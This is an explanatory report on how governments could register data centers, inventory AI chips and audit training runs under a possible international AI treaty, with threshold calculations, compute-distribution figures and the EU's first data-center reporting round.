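# Can Governments Monitor the AI Chips, Data Centers and Developers Within Their Borders?

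## What a treaty would ask a government to know

To build an AI model such as the one behind ChatGPT, a company, called the developer, collects text, images and code and uses them to adjust billions of numbers in a mathematical model until it performs well. This very large computation, called a training run, takes weeks or months, and the computing power it uses is called compute. Training runs use AI chips, which are processors designed to do many calculations at once. The best known are Nvidia's data-center GPUs. Tens of thousands of these chips may be housed in one data center, a building with enough electricity, cooling and cabling to run them all.

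A treaty on advanced AI would probably target this computation, because chips are physical objects that can be counted, while data and algorithms are easy to copy and therefore hard to monitor. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, reports that one company, TSMC, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, and that the computing used in frontier training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. But a treaty binds states, and companies own most of the chips, so a government that signed a treaty would first have to find out what is on its own territory.

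### One rented training run

Suppose a developer in Toronto wants to train a model but owns no chips. It rents 10,000 for a month from an American cloud company, which keeps them in a leased hall in Malaysia. This kind of arrangement is ordinary. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of what cloud companies could do for AI regulators, explains that developers often rent because building a large data center costs so much upfront.

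Nvidia designs the chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. Nvidia's order book and TSMC's production records show how many chips exist and who first bought them, often a server maker, but not who owns the finished servers after they are resold. When the servers enter Malaysia, the importer files a customs declaration listing their description, quantity and consignee. This declaration is the first record in the chain that the Malaysian government itself holds.

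The servers then go into a building that belongs to a local landlord. This is colocation: the landlord rents out space and power, and the tenants install their own machines. The landlord has a lease and an electricity meter, and little reason to know which chips are in the racks. The tenant here is the American cloud company. It is the operator, the company that runs a data center or sells cloud services from it, and its inventory lists the machines one by one. (The chips might belong to yet another company that leases them to the operator.)

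When the Toronto developer signs a contract, the operator learns who is paying, for how many chips and for how long. It may learn more if the law requires know-your-customer checks, in which a provider must establish who its customer is, who owns it and what the service is for. Heim and colleagues think the billing data and basic technical data on hardware use that providers already have would probably be enough to tell a large training run from other work and estimate its size.

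The size of a run is a number of FLOP, or floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps of which it consists. The estimate is a multiplication:

FLOP = chips × seconds × operations per second per chip × share of that speed actually achieved

If each of the 10,000 chips can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice, together they would perform 10^25 operations (FLOP) in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Training the most powerful systems of 2024 took about that much computation, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). An invoice for the chips and a log of their utilization would therefore give a government much of what it needs to estimate the computation used in a training run.

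However, the operator cannot establish what data went into the model, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without direct access to the developer's code and data. Those are in Toronto, along with the training logs and test results. The finished model is a file of numbers, called weights, which the developer can download without a customs check. Shavit (2023), who proposes monitoring training through the chips in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that others can then copy the weights undetectably and run the model on consumer hardware. A government that learns of a forbidden run after it has ended may therefore be too late to stop the model from spreading.

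Some developers own their data centers. The landlord, operator and customer are then one company, so officials have no outside party's invoices to compare with the developer's account.

### Three jobs, and why the order matters

In this example, Malaysia is the host state, the country where the data center is located. A treaty body, the international office that administers an agreement, would want Malaysia to do three things.

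A treaty would ask a government, among other things, to list its data centers. The list would show where large-scale training could take place. Wasil and colleagues treat an unauthorized data center, one that exceeds an agreed limit on computing capacity or networking, as a violation in its own right. Inspectors also cannot visit a data center they do not know about.

Malaysia would also have to account for its AI chips, so that the treaty body knows how much computing power the country holds and whether any chips are missing. A list of buildings would not be enough, since two halls of the same size can hold very different machines. Chips also differ in performance, so analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total performance. US export controls rate each chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of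 operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second has a TPP of 16,000.

The remaining task is to audit training runs to find out what the chips computed and whether the developer followed the rules. A forbidden run can take place on declared chips in a declared data center. Shavit notes that training a model for social benefit and training one for crime require the same hardware and differ at most in code and data, so a government can't tell them apart by watching the building from outside.

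An audit of chips depends on a complete list of them. In Shavit's scheme, inspectors examine a random sample of declared chips for traces of a forbidden training run. Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips and uses 10,000 of them for such a run. If inspection always detects the traces on a chip that was used, a sample of 44 has a 99% chance of exposing the run, because 0.9^44 is about 0.01. If the run instead used 10,000 undeclared chips, inspectors would miss it even if they examined all 100,000 declared ones.

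The authority therefore needs coverage, which is the share of existing facilities, chips or training runs that it knows about. Coverage is hard to measure because the authority has no record of what it has missed. It also depends on the treaty's numerical thresholds, which set how small a facility or run can be and still count.

### How a state breaks a promise by accident

Much of nuclear arms control concerned things that governments owned. Shavit cites the precedent of the START treaties, under which Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles at random. The Russian government may have wanted to hide things from the inspectors, but it knew how many missiles it had.

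Under an AI treaty, a government would be making promises on behalf of other people. If the treaty obliged each host state to report every training run above a certain size, a Malaysian ministry might write to the operators it knows of, collect their answers and file a return. The return would omit the Toronto run if the American company had signed the contract at home and nobody had thought to ask the landlord who his tenant was. Malaysia would then have made a false declaration and breached the treaty, even though no official had lied.

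Heim and colleagues say governments lack this knowledge because frontier development happens largely in private companies, and governments often rely on what those companies report about themselves. The companies have growing reasons to obscure what they are doing. Scholars of compliance disagree about how many treaty breaches are deliberate and how many happen because a government is unable to comply, and another government may be unable to tell which kind it is seeing.

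Such accidents would also fall unevenly across countries. Shavit assumes that the inspected party will break a rule only if it can still appear compliant. Such a developer would look for a country where nobody is checking, and renting makes this easy. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers can rent data-center capacity in another jurisdiction to get around checks that depend on tracing or locating hardware. The states with the poorest coverage could therefore end up hosting the runs that most need monitoring.

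### What capacity consists of

A government's capacity to do all this has at least four parts: legal power, technical skill, money and access to records. A state can be strong in one and lack another entirely.

Legal power is the right to make the landlord, the operator and the developer register, answer questions and admit inspectors, and to penalize them if they refuse. Without it, the ministry in the example can only ask for their cooperation. The ministry also needs technical skill, because if it receives a log of chip activity from 10,000 machines, somebody has to be able to tell a training run from a busy chatbot service.

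Access to records is separate from the legal right to them. The law may entitle an official to a document that no one ever created, or one stored on a server in Seattle under another country's privacy rules. Companies also sometimes volunteer records that no law could have forced them to provide.

A government with funding can pay for inspectors, software and lawyers. It can also build skill slowly, if there are people to hire, but more funding won't give it jurisdiction over a foreign company.

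Better hardware might eventually reduce the need for skilled inspectors. The UN board discusses chips that would attest to properties of a training run, so that verification would rely less on an auditor's ability to oversee a growing number of uses. Expert estimates of what that would take range from two years and tens of millions of dollars, at the optimistic end, to totally impossible. A treaty signed soon would have to begin with company reports and audit trails, which government staff would have to read.

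### Checking companies and checking states

Shavit distinguishes domestic oversight, in which a government checks the companies within its borders, from international oversight, in which other governments or an international body check compliance across countries, including by governments themselves. A government can use its police and courts to enforce domestic monitoring, but international verification relies mostly on consent, since inspectors enter a country with its government's permission.

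Wasil and colleagues sort ten verification methods by how much cooperation they need. A rival country can use five without the other country's cooperation: remote sensing (mainly by satellite), whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three kinds of inspection, covering data centers, chip factories and developers, require the host country's permission. The last two methods, location tracking and automatic reports from the chips, depend on rules about how manufacturers build the hardware.

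Even the methods that need no permission work best when their results can be checked against a declaration. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which verifies nuclear commitments, uses satellite images to evaluate what states have told it and to plan its inspections. According to Wasil and colleagues, a surge in chip imports points to cheating when it far exceeds the known needs of a region's declared facilities. If the government has declared nothing, or has declared a guess, there is no baseline for that comparison. An inspection requires still more from the host. The inspectors need an address, a right to enter a private building, and somebody who can order the company to produce its logs. The national authority, the office that carries out a treaty at home and reports to the treaty body, has to provide all of this under domestic law.

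A treaty would depend only partly on a government's own list of data centers, because a satellite image or an employee's tip can expose one that the national authority has missed or concealed. But Wasil and colleagues expect that coarse energy measurements may detect only large violations, and they list ways to evade the other methods, including concealed cooling, shell companies and the use of older chips. Outside checks can fill a few large gaps in a national list, but they are a poor substitute for one.

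The UN board describes a reporting scheme in which a developer would notify either its host government or a designated international body before a large run, and the cloud provider would confirm that notice before releasing the chips. If notices went straight to the international body, it would take over some of the government's work, and a weak ministry would do less harm to the scheme. National law would still have to require the provider to check.

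### Diplomacy at the end of 2026

As of early December 2026, no treaty in force limits compute or obliges a state to do any of these jobs, and the United States has been arguing against new institutions that might supervise them. A White House official said before a meeting of the G20 group of large economies opened in North Carolina on September 1 that Washington would press members not to establish AI oversight bodies (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, 2026). Canada signalled that it would take the opposite position. By September 3 the members had agreed on principles for emerging technologies, and IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) describes their aim as faster innovation, investment and growth.

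The United States and China have made two modest agreements. At a Washington summit in September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). On November 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither agreement, as reported, requires anyone to count chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, in the week of Bessent's statement, the US Commerce Department tightened Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centers overseas. Rented compute already concerns governments, but here the United States is acting through its own export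 controls.

On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will seek during its 2027 presidency of the G20. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks. AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The second and third guardrails would require something like the audit of developers described above. The announcement does not propose a limit on compute, a register of data centers or an inventory of chips.

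Britain has technical skill and money but less legal power. Its AI Security Institute, a government body, evaluates frontier models, and Burnham has offered that expertise to other countries. The latest budget put another £500 million into a package that covers testing frontier AI, cyber defenses and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. Burnham asked the AI companies to be transparent, and the government wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A separate bill would bring data centers under cybersecurity rules and require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. This would give the state some legal power over the operators, though for cybersecurity rather than for monitoring AI.

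The institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami. Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026) gives the dates of the meeting as December 14 and 15. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. The G20 cannot compel anybody, and its current president has spent the autumn opposing new oversight bodies, so a compact would be more likely to set shared standards than to create an international inspectorate. Each government would then have to apply those standards at home with whatever laws, staff and records it has.

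## Deciding what to count, and which countries have anything to count

How much work a treaty creates depends heavily on its thresholds. A government that must find every building with 30,000 AI chips may have ten addresses to check, or none. If it must find every room with 20 chips, it also has to ask universities, hospitals, banks and small companies.

Existing rules use different units because lawmakers wrote them for different purposes. The European Union requires a data center to report once its installed IT equipment can draw 500 kW, and a proposed US survey would start at 1 MW. A US export rule sets a threshold of 12,000,000 TPP (total processing performance), added up over all the chips concerned. The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

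The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far smarter than humans, has drafted a treaty with much lower thresholds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have states declare every cluster of chips above 16 H100-equivalents and report every training run above 10^22 FLOP.

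### From watts to chips to training runs

Converting these lines into Nvidia H100s shows how far apart they are. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or 15,840. Nvidia rates the chip itself at 700 watts, but the server's other processors, memory, fans and network equipment also draw power. An Nvidia server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kW, or nearly 1.3 kW per chip.

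An H100 has a TPP of 15,840, so 12,000,000 TPP is about 760 H100s, which draw about 1 MW. The export rule and the proposed survey therefore start at about the same facility size if the facility uses only H100s.

The number of chips a training run needs also depends on how long the run can last. At 40% utilization, one H100 performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP in that time needs about 32,000 chips and 42 MW of IT power. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs a tenth of that.

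| Threshold | H100s | IT power | FLOP possible in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, declared cluster (16 H100-equivalents) | 16 | 21 kW | 5 × 10^22 |
| MIRI draft, banned training run (10^24 FLOP) | 320 | 420 kW | 10^24 |
| EU data-center reporting (500 kW) | 380 | 500 kW | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| US export rule (12,000,000 TPP) | 760 | 1 MW | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| Proposed US survey (1 MW) | 770 | 1 MW | 2.4 × 10^24 |
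| EU AI Act (10^25 FLOP) | 3,200 | 4.2 MW | 10^25 |
| Ten times the AI Act's line (10^26 FLOP) | 32,000 | 42 MW | 10^26 |

The 90 days are only an assumption, and a developer willing to train for longer could exceed a training limit in a much smaller building. The 760 chips at the export rule's threshold would reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over a year. To catch such runs, a treaty would have to set its threshold for buildings well below its threshold for models.

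An H100 performs twice as many operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so a developer who can train in 8-bit needs only half as many chips to reach the same FLOP count in the same time. The chip's TPP is the same in both formats, because TPP is operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation.

A threshold in watts also has to specify whether it refers to total power or only IT power, and to capacity or average consumption. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that cooling and other overheads add 20–50% to a data center's IT power, so a site that draws 1 MW at the meter might have room for only 510 to 640 H100s. Average consumption is also typically just 60–80% of capacity, so a regulator who relied on electricity bills would underestimate the site's capacity. And because a threshold in watts applies to every kind of server, much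 of what an authority finds above 500 kW will be web hosting or banking systems with no AI chips.

### A treaty that starts at 16 chips

Scher and colleagues set their limits low because they want to stop AI from advancing, and because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model. Their draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.

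The draft sets a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, which is further training of a finished model. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Many of these models have public weights, so a treaty could no longer keep people from using them, but it could restrict large modifications.

Each government would have 120 days to locate every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, or 253,440 TPP, and move it into a declared facility if it was not already in one. It would then give the treaty's technical body a register of the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. It would also announce each planned transfer of AI chips 14 days ahead. To stop owners from splitting a cluster on paper, the definition includes all chips at the same location, and chips elsewhere if the connection between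 their machines exceeds 25 gigabits a second. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would count, as would a single rack of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips.

The limit of 16 is a compromise. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private person would exceed the limit by accident. On fairly optimistic assumptions (8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization), they would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. An undeclared cluster just below the limit could therefore evade the reporting rule quite easily, but it would be too slow to make a banned run practical.

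Small clusters are the hardest to find. Scher and colleagues consider data centers with 100,000 chips easy to find and those with 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000, and below 100 they expect the search to become quite difficult. Under the draft, every government would have four months to do this, which they think will be challenging. They mention a phased alternative in which states would declare sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, those above 10,000 in the next 30, and smaller ones later, but this would give a dishonest government more time to hide chips.

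The authors acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. The draft is still useful as an example of what very low thresholds would require.

### Why a fixed line moves

A threshold set in watts corresponds to more computing power with each generation of chips. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter, lists one chip with a TPP of 15,800 at 700 watts and another with a TPP of 60,000 at 1,400 watts. The second has nearly four times the TPP at twice the wattage. Their memory sizes match those of Nvidia's H200 and its newer B300, respectively. The H200 has the same computing speed as the H100.

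Two hundred of these newer chips would reach 12,000,000 TPP. They would draw about 520 kW if the rest of the server's power use grows in proportion. The site would cross the export rule's threshold and barely qualify for European reporting, but it would draw only about half the proposed survey's 1 MW. Part of the improvement probably comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which raises the rating but is more useful for running models than for training them, so the gain for a training run would be smaller.

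A threshold in TPP avoids this problem, but the number of sites above it grows quickly. Total AI computing capacity has risen about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. A register that an office can manage when the treaty is signed could be several times longer two years later, with the same staff to maintain it.

Raising the threshold would keep the register short, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10^23 in three years, which 120 H100s could perform in 90 days.

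Counting operations per second also misses some of what makes chips useful. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Running agents depends on memory and the connections between chips as well as arithmetic. This omission may be tolerable for a treaty about training, and Scher and colleagues argue that speed matters more than the other properties. A treaty that also limited how many AI agents a country could run would need another unit.

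### Where the computing power is

The broadest figures cover ordinary data-center space. According to the World Bank's *Compute*, a chapter in a 2025 report, high-income countries had 77% of the world's colocation capacity in June 2025, measured in megawatts. Upper-middle-income countries had 18%, lower-middle-income countries 5% and low-income countries less than 0.1%. The United States alone had nearly 40%. These figures exclude data centers that companies such as Google build for themselves and include ones with no AI chips, so they are better evidence of which governments already deal with a data-center industry than of where anyone could train a large model.

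AI computing is more concentrated. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States as of May 2025. The EU had less than 5% of high-performance AI compute. Europe's publicly reported major AI data centers appear to have less computing power combined than one site in Indiana that Amazon built for the developer Anthropic. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no publicly known major site in operation.

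The newest estimate, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, relies on customs records. It puts 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Other countries hold the remaining 18% or so. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the American share reached 78% in the first half of 2026. China's share is about 18% rather than 10% when measured by number of chips, because China relies more on slower chips. A treaty that allotted quotas or inspections by chip count would therefore treat China's share as nearly twice as large as a treaty that measured compute in H100-equivalents would.

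All these figures have large gaps. The World Bank says that companies guard such information as a trade secret, governments may withhold it for security reasons, and no common reporting standard exists. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese numbers in Epoch AI's cluster data as lower bounds. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* listed 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, which leaves more than half at sites not yet listed.

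### Three groups of states

A few states host frontier-scale sites, where a developer could train the most powerful models. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe 100 MW as large but no longer frontier scale. The United States clearly has frontier-scale sites, and China does too, although its sites are fewer and smaller. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that China had three of the world's 60 largest AI data centers by July 2026. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the estimated capacity of the largest one, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The United Arab Emirates might soon join these two countries, since Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a project there takes about 22 months from approval to running chips, slightly less than in the United States, not counting delays from the war in Iran.

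These governments would have to do all three jobs on a large scale, and other states would demand the most proof from them. The US government would at least be dealing mainly with its own companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, all headquartered in the United States, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

A larger group of countries has some big sites, often under foreign operators. Epoch AI's catalog lists two in the Malaysian state of Johor. Britain, Germany and Japan also belong to this group. They were leaders in scientific supercomputing but play only marginal roles in AI, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). These governments could list the largest buildings fairly quickly. Learning which chips are inside and who is using them would be harder, because a foreign operator may keep those records abroad.

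Hosting an industry also gives a government less influence than it might seem. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) compares where companies in the AI supply chain have their headquarters with where the work takes place, across 47 countries and territories. Vietnamese companies hold one position in the chain, while Vietnam's territory hosts four. Swiss companies hold nine, while Switzerland hosts one. Liu and Turobov stress that neither a headquarters nor local operations are enough to establish government control. Malaysia can send an inspector to the building but may be unable to compel the customer. Canada has the opposite problem in the earlier example of the Toronto developer.

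Most countries have almost no AI compute. Researchers at Oxford counted about 30 countries with AI data centers in 2025. A government without any such data centers would mainly have to check that it had nothing to declare, because otherwise nobody would know whether a blank return was true. It could ask electricity companies about large new connections, customs officers about server imports, and universities and local cloud companies about their machines. It would have to repeat these checks, since a developer could rent a hall and fill it with servers within months.

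Some wealthy countries are hard to classify. When Phillips-Robins and colleagues wrote, Australia had no major AI site operating but had plans for a gigawatt-scale project, so it would need to prepare as a host country before it had much to count.

### How far concentration helps

If a treaty covered only very large facilities, most governments would have little to do, because a 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP needs tens of thousands of H100s. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centers with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents, so other countries could check a weak government's list of data centers from outside. They also expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could bring in nearly all other states, or suppress dangerous projects in those that refused.

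This concentration may well last for some years. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026) models trade in AI computing among 85 countries and finds that cheap electricity rarely makes a developing country competitive. Hardware makes up most of the cost and is priced globally, so production costs differ by only 12–20% between countries. Buyers' doubts about regulation or political stability can cancel a country's cost advantage. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that speed of construction matters most, which makes the ranking less stable. In their model, India would rise from fifth to second place if it could build a year faster.

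But a small share of the world's compute can be a large amount. The 60 or so sites that Liang describes have the capacity of about 12 million H100s, roughly 27% of the world total, which implies a total of about 44 million. If the countries other than the United States and China hold 18% of that, they have about 8 million H100-equivalents, which would be enough for some 250 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP. The estimate is rough, and the chips are scattered over many sites and busy with other work. Still, it supports Scher and colleagues' argument that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total.

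Watching only the best-known developers would leave a similar gap, because Epoch AI finds that a large part of the world's AI compute is not used by the top AI companies. A chip's location is also weak evidence of who uses it, since developers can rent chips abroad.

At lower thresholds, many more countries have something to count. Training a model with 10^23 FLOP costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, according to Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019*. Many universities and mid-sized companies could afford that, and about 32 H100s could finish the training in 90 days. Under the MIRI draft's limit of 16 chips, even a fairly poor country might have a few clusters to find, and the draft says clusters in that size range would probably be the hardest to find.

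Smuggling gives governments something to monitor at any threshold they choose. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total compute. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites another estimate of more than 450,000 chips in 2024 and 2025 alone. Even Epoch AI's low figure would be enough for nine simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP.

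Those chips passed through other countries on the way. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is large, but it doesn't prove smuggling, because two customs services can describe the same shipment differently. A country without a data center can still become part of such a route if it has a port, a few trading companies and customs officers who can't recognize an AI server. A treaty could set a high threshold for data centers so that most governments wouldn't have to search for small clusters, but it would still need reliable trade records from nearly all of them.

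## Listing the data centers

Once a treaty has set its threshold, each government needs a list of the data centers above it. An office starting from nothing would have to define what counts as a site, make someone responsible for reporting each one, number the sites, collect the reports, check them against other records and inspect the sites. The European Union has attempted the first four steps to monitor energy use. Its results give a fair idea of how complete a new register is after the first round of reporting, in countries with experienced civil services and a legal duty to report already in force.

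### What counts as a site, and who reports it

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) applies its 500 kW threshold to the combined rated demand of the servers, storage and network equipment installed in the computer rooms. A hall designed for 20 MW that so far holds 300 kW of equipment falls below the threshold. The survey the US government proposed in November 2026 would include that hall because the survey uses design capacity. Design capacity is probably the better measure for a treaty, since a developer can fill an empty hall faster than an office can update a register.

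A similar problem arises if a treaty lists each data center on a campus separately, as the European rule requires. Unless the treaty added the entries together, an operator could put 400 kW in each of four neighboring halls and stay below a 500 kW threshold with 1.6 MW in total. The US definition also covers campuses whose buildings share power and cooling, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). A treaty could use the same test to treat such a campus as one site.

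The law must then name a company responsible for each site. The European rule requires the operator to report, and in a colocation center it counts the landlord as the operator. If the Malaysian hall in the earlier example were in Europe, the local landlord would have to report it. The American cloud company would count as a customer, and the form has fields for the owner and operator but none for customers. The landlord is a practical choice because it is easy to find and can't move the building, but it knows the least about the machines.

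### Site numbers and missed deadlines

A permanent number for each site lets officials match its electricity records, building permit and last year's return, even if the building has changed owners. If the office issues numbers to every site it already knows about, it can also see which returns are missing.

In Europe, national coordinators were responsible for issuing numbers to data center operators, so a company had to deal with a separate coordinator in each country where it had sites. Most coordinators weren't ready. At a webinar on September 6, 2024, nine days before the reporting deadline, the Commission told operators not to file until they had their numbers (Dietrich, 2024, *EED reporting limps out of the gate*). Only Germany and the Netherlands, which already had national laws, enforced a deadline that year.

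### What the first European round found

By June 2025, 770 of the EU's estimated 2,199 data centers (35%) had reported, according to the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), which outside consultants and researchers wrote. Six countries supplied no usable data, and another five had only one or two reporting sites each.

| Country | Estimated data centers | Reporting | Share |
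|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Poland | 87 | 36 | 41% |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| Romania | 59 | 0 | 0% |
| Czechia | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| EU total | 2,199 | 770 | 35% |

These shares are rough, because nobody knows the true totals. The researchers relied on industry associations and on a commercial directory that operators join voluntarily, because no government could give them a full count of its country's data centers. Another directory lists 529 data centers in Germany, which would lower German coverage to 63%. For the Netherlands, Dietrich cites a trade association's count of 128 and a directory's count of 296, so the 85 Dutch returns could represent between 29% and 66% of the country's data centers.

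The totals also include an unknown number of sites below 500 kW, which most countries don't require to report. More than 35% of the sites legally required to report may therefore have done so.

Most reasons for the gaps were administrative. Germany and the Netherlands submitted their data late, and Ireland struggled to set up a collection system. Some colocation companies lacked figures for their tenants' machines or had signed contracts that kept those figures confidential. Officials sent reminders but couldn't reach operators they hadn't identified. At a workshop, 75% of the 71 poll respondents rated the reporting process difficult or fairly difficult.

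The returns that did arrive contained errors. Mean installed power was 17,075 kW, while the median was 1,287 kW. The energy figures suggest that a few very large sites don't fully explain this gap. Mean IT energy use was 15.5 million kWh for the year, equivalent to a constant draw of about 1,760 kW, or only 10% of mean installed power. The same calculation with the two medians gives a much more believable 48%.

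The assessment attributes such discrepancies to outliers and possibly to mistaken units. A single unit error could account for most of a discrepancy. If someone at a 10 MW site entered the figure in watts, the database would record it as 10 million kW, which would add about 13,000 kW to the mean of 770 sites. Another 183 sites had missing or implausible full-load hours, which measure how long a site would have to run at full power to use the energy it reported. Some figures exceeded 8,760 hours, the number of hours in a year. The EU's software had no automatic checks to catch such entries. A government that passed these totals on to a treaty body could have unintentionally overstated its capacity several times over.

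A second round followed in 2025. In March 2026 the European Commission published further draft rules, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/…* (2026), which it planned to adopt in the second quarter. The draft calls for automatic warnings about illogical entries and for public efficiency labels from August 2027. By August 15 each year, every government would also have to state whether reporting on its territory was complete. A government can't know that without a second list to compare with the register, and the draft's articles don't require one. Under those articles, audits of the returns are only an option to consider in a review due by March 2029.

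The draft would also exempt data centers used only for defense and civil protection. A treaty with the same exemption would leave out some of the sites that rival governments worry about most.

### The American and Chinese approaches

The United States has no national register of data centers yet. In 2026 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistical agency, ran voluntary pilot surveys in Texas, Washington state, and the Northern Virginia and Washington, DC, area. It identified 196 companies there and asked each about at least one data center, which is enough to test a questionnaire but not to count all the sites. In an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA (2026) called the pilots a necessary step toward a mandatory national survey and said it planned a second set in at least three more states.

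On November 27 the agency proposed an annual survey of every data center designed for at least 1 MW of IT load, to begin in 2027. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) gives the official estimate of 1,400 respondents, who would together spend 12,200 hours a year on the forms, at a cost of about $1.2 million. That is roughly $830 each, a trivial sum for a company with a data center. The notice doesn't list the questions or specify whether companies would have to answer them. Comments are open until January 26, 2027.

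The EIA would publish only aggregate figures, under a confidentiality law that also limits the use of individual answers to statistics. An office enforcing a treaty would therefore need its own legal power to collect the same information.

The EIA has already abandoned one survey because it moved too fast. In 2024 it began asking cryptocurrency miners about their energy use under an emergency authorization. An industry group in Texas sued, objecting to the lack of a full review and to questions about proprietary data. Utility Dive reports that the EIA withdrew the survey and agreed to destroy the answers. Governments would be tempted to skip a full review too under a treaty like the MIRI draft, which gives them 120 days to find every cluster.

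Some members of Congress want stronger rules. A bill introduced in late October would have the EIA publish information on existing and proposed data centers, including who owns them, and would fine companies that fail to report up to $1 million a day (Edwards, 2026, *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water*). Another bill would require yearly environmental reports from AI data centers above 50 MW (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory*). A third would create a federal permit system (Edwards, 2026, *New data center bill would shield households from higher electricity, water bills*). All three bills will lapse when the new Congress begins in January unless they become law first.

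China's 2023 rules on energy reviews required any investment project expected to use at least 5 million kWh of electricity a year, or about 570 kW running constantly, to pass a government review before construction started. The European threshold is similar, but a European data center that opened in January 2025 didn't have to report until May 2026. A review before construction gives officials an early list of planned sites, although it records a forecast rather than the equipment installed later. It also gives other countries little assurance if only Chinese officials can see the files.

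### Checking the returns against other records

A register built from companies' own reports lists only the companies that chose to comply, so the authority needs records from other sources. If the register stops growing while electricity companies keep connecting large new customers, some data centers may be missing from it.

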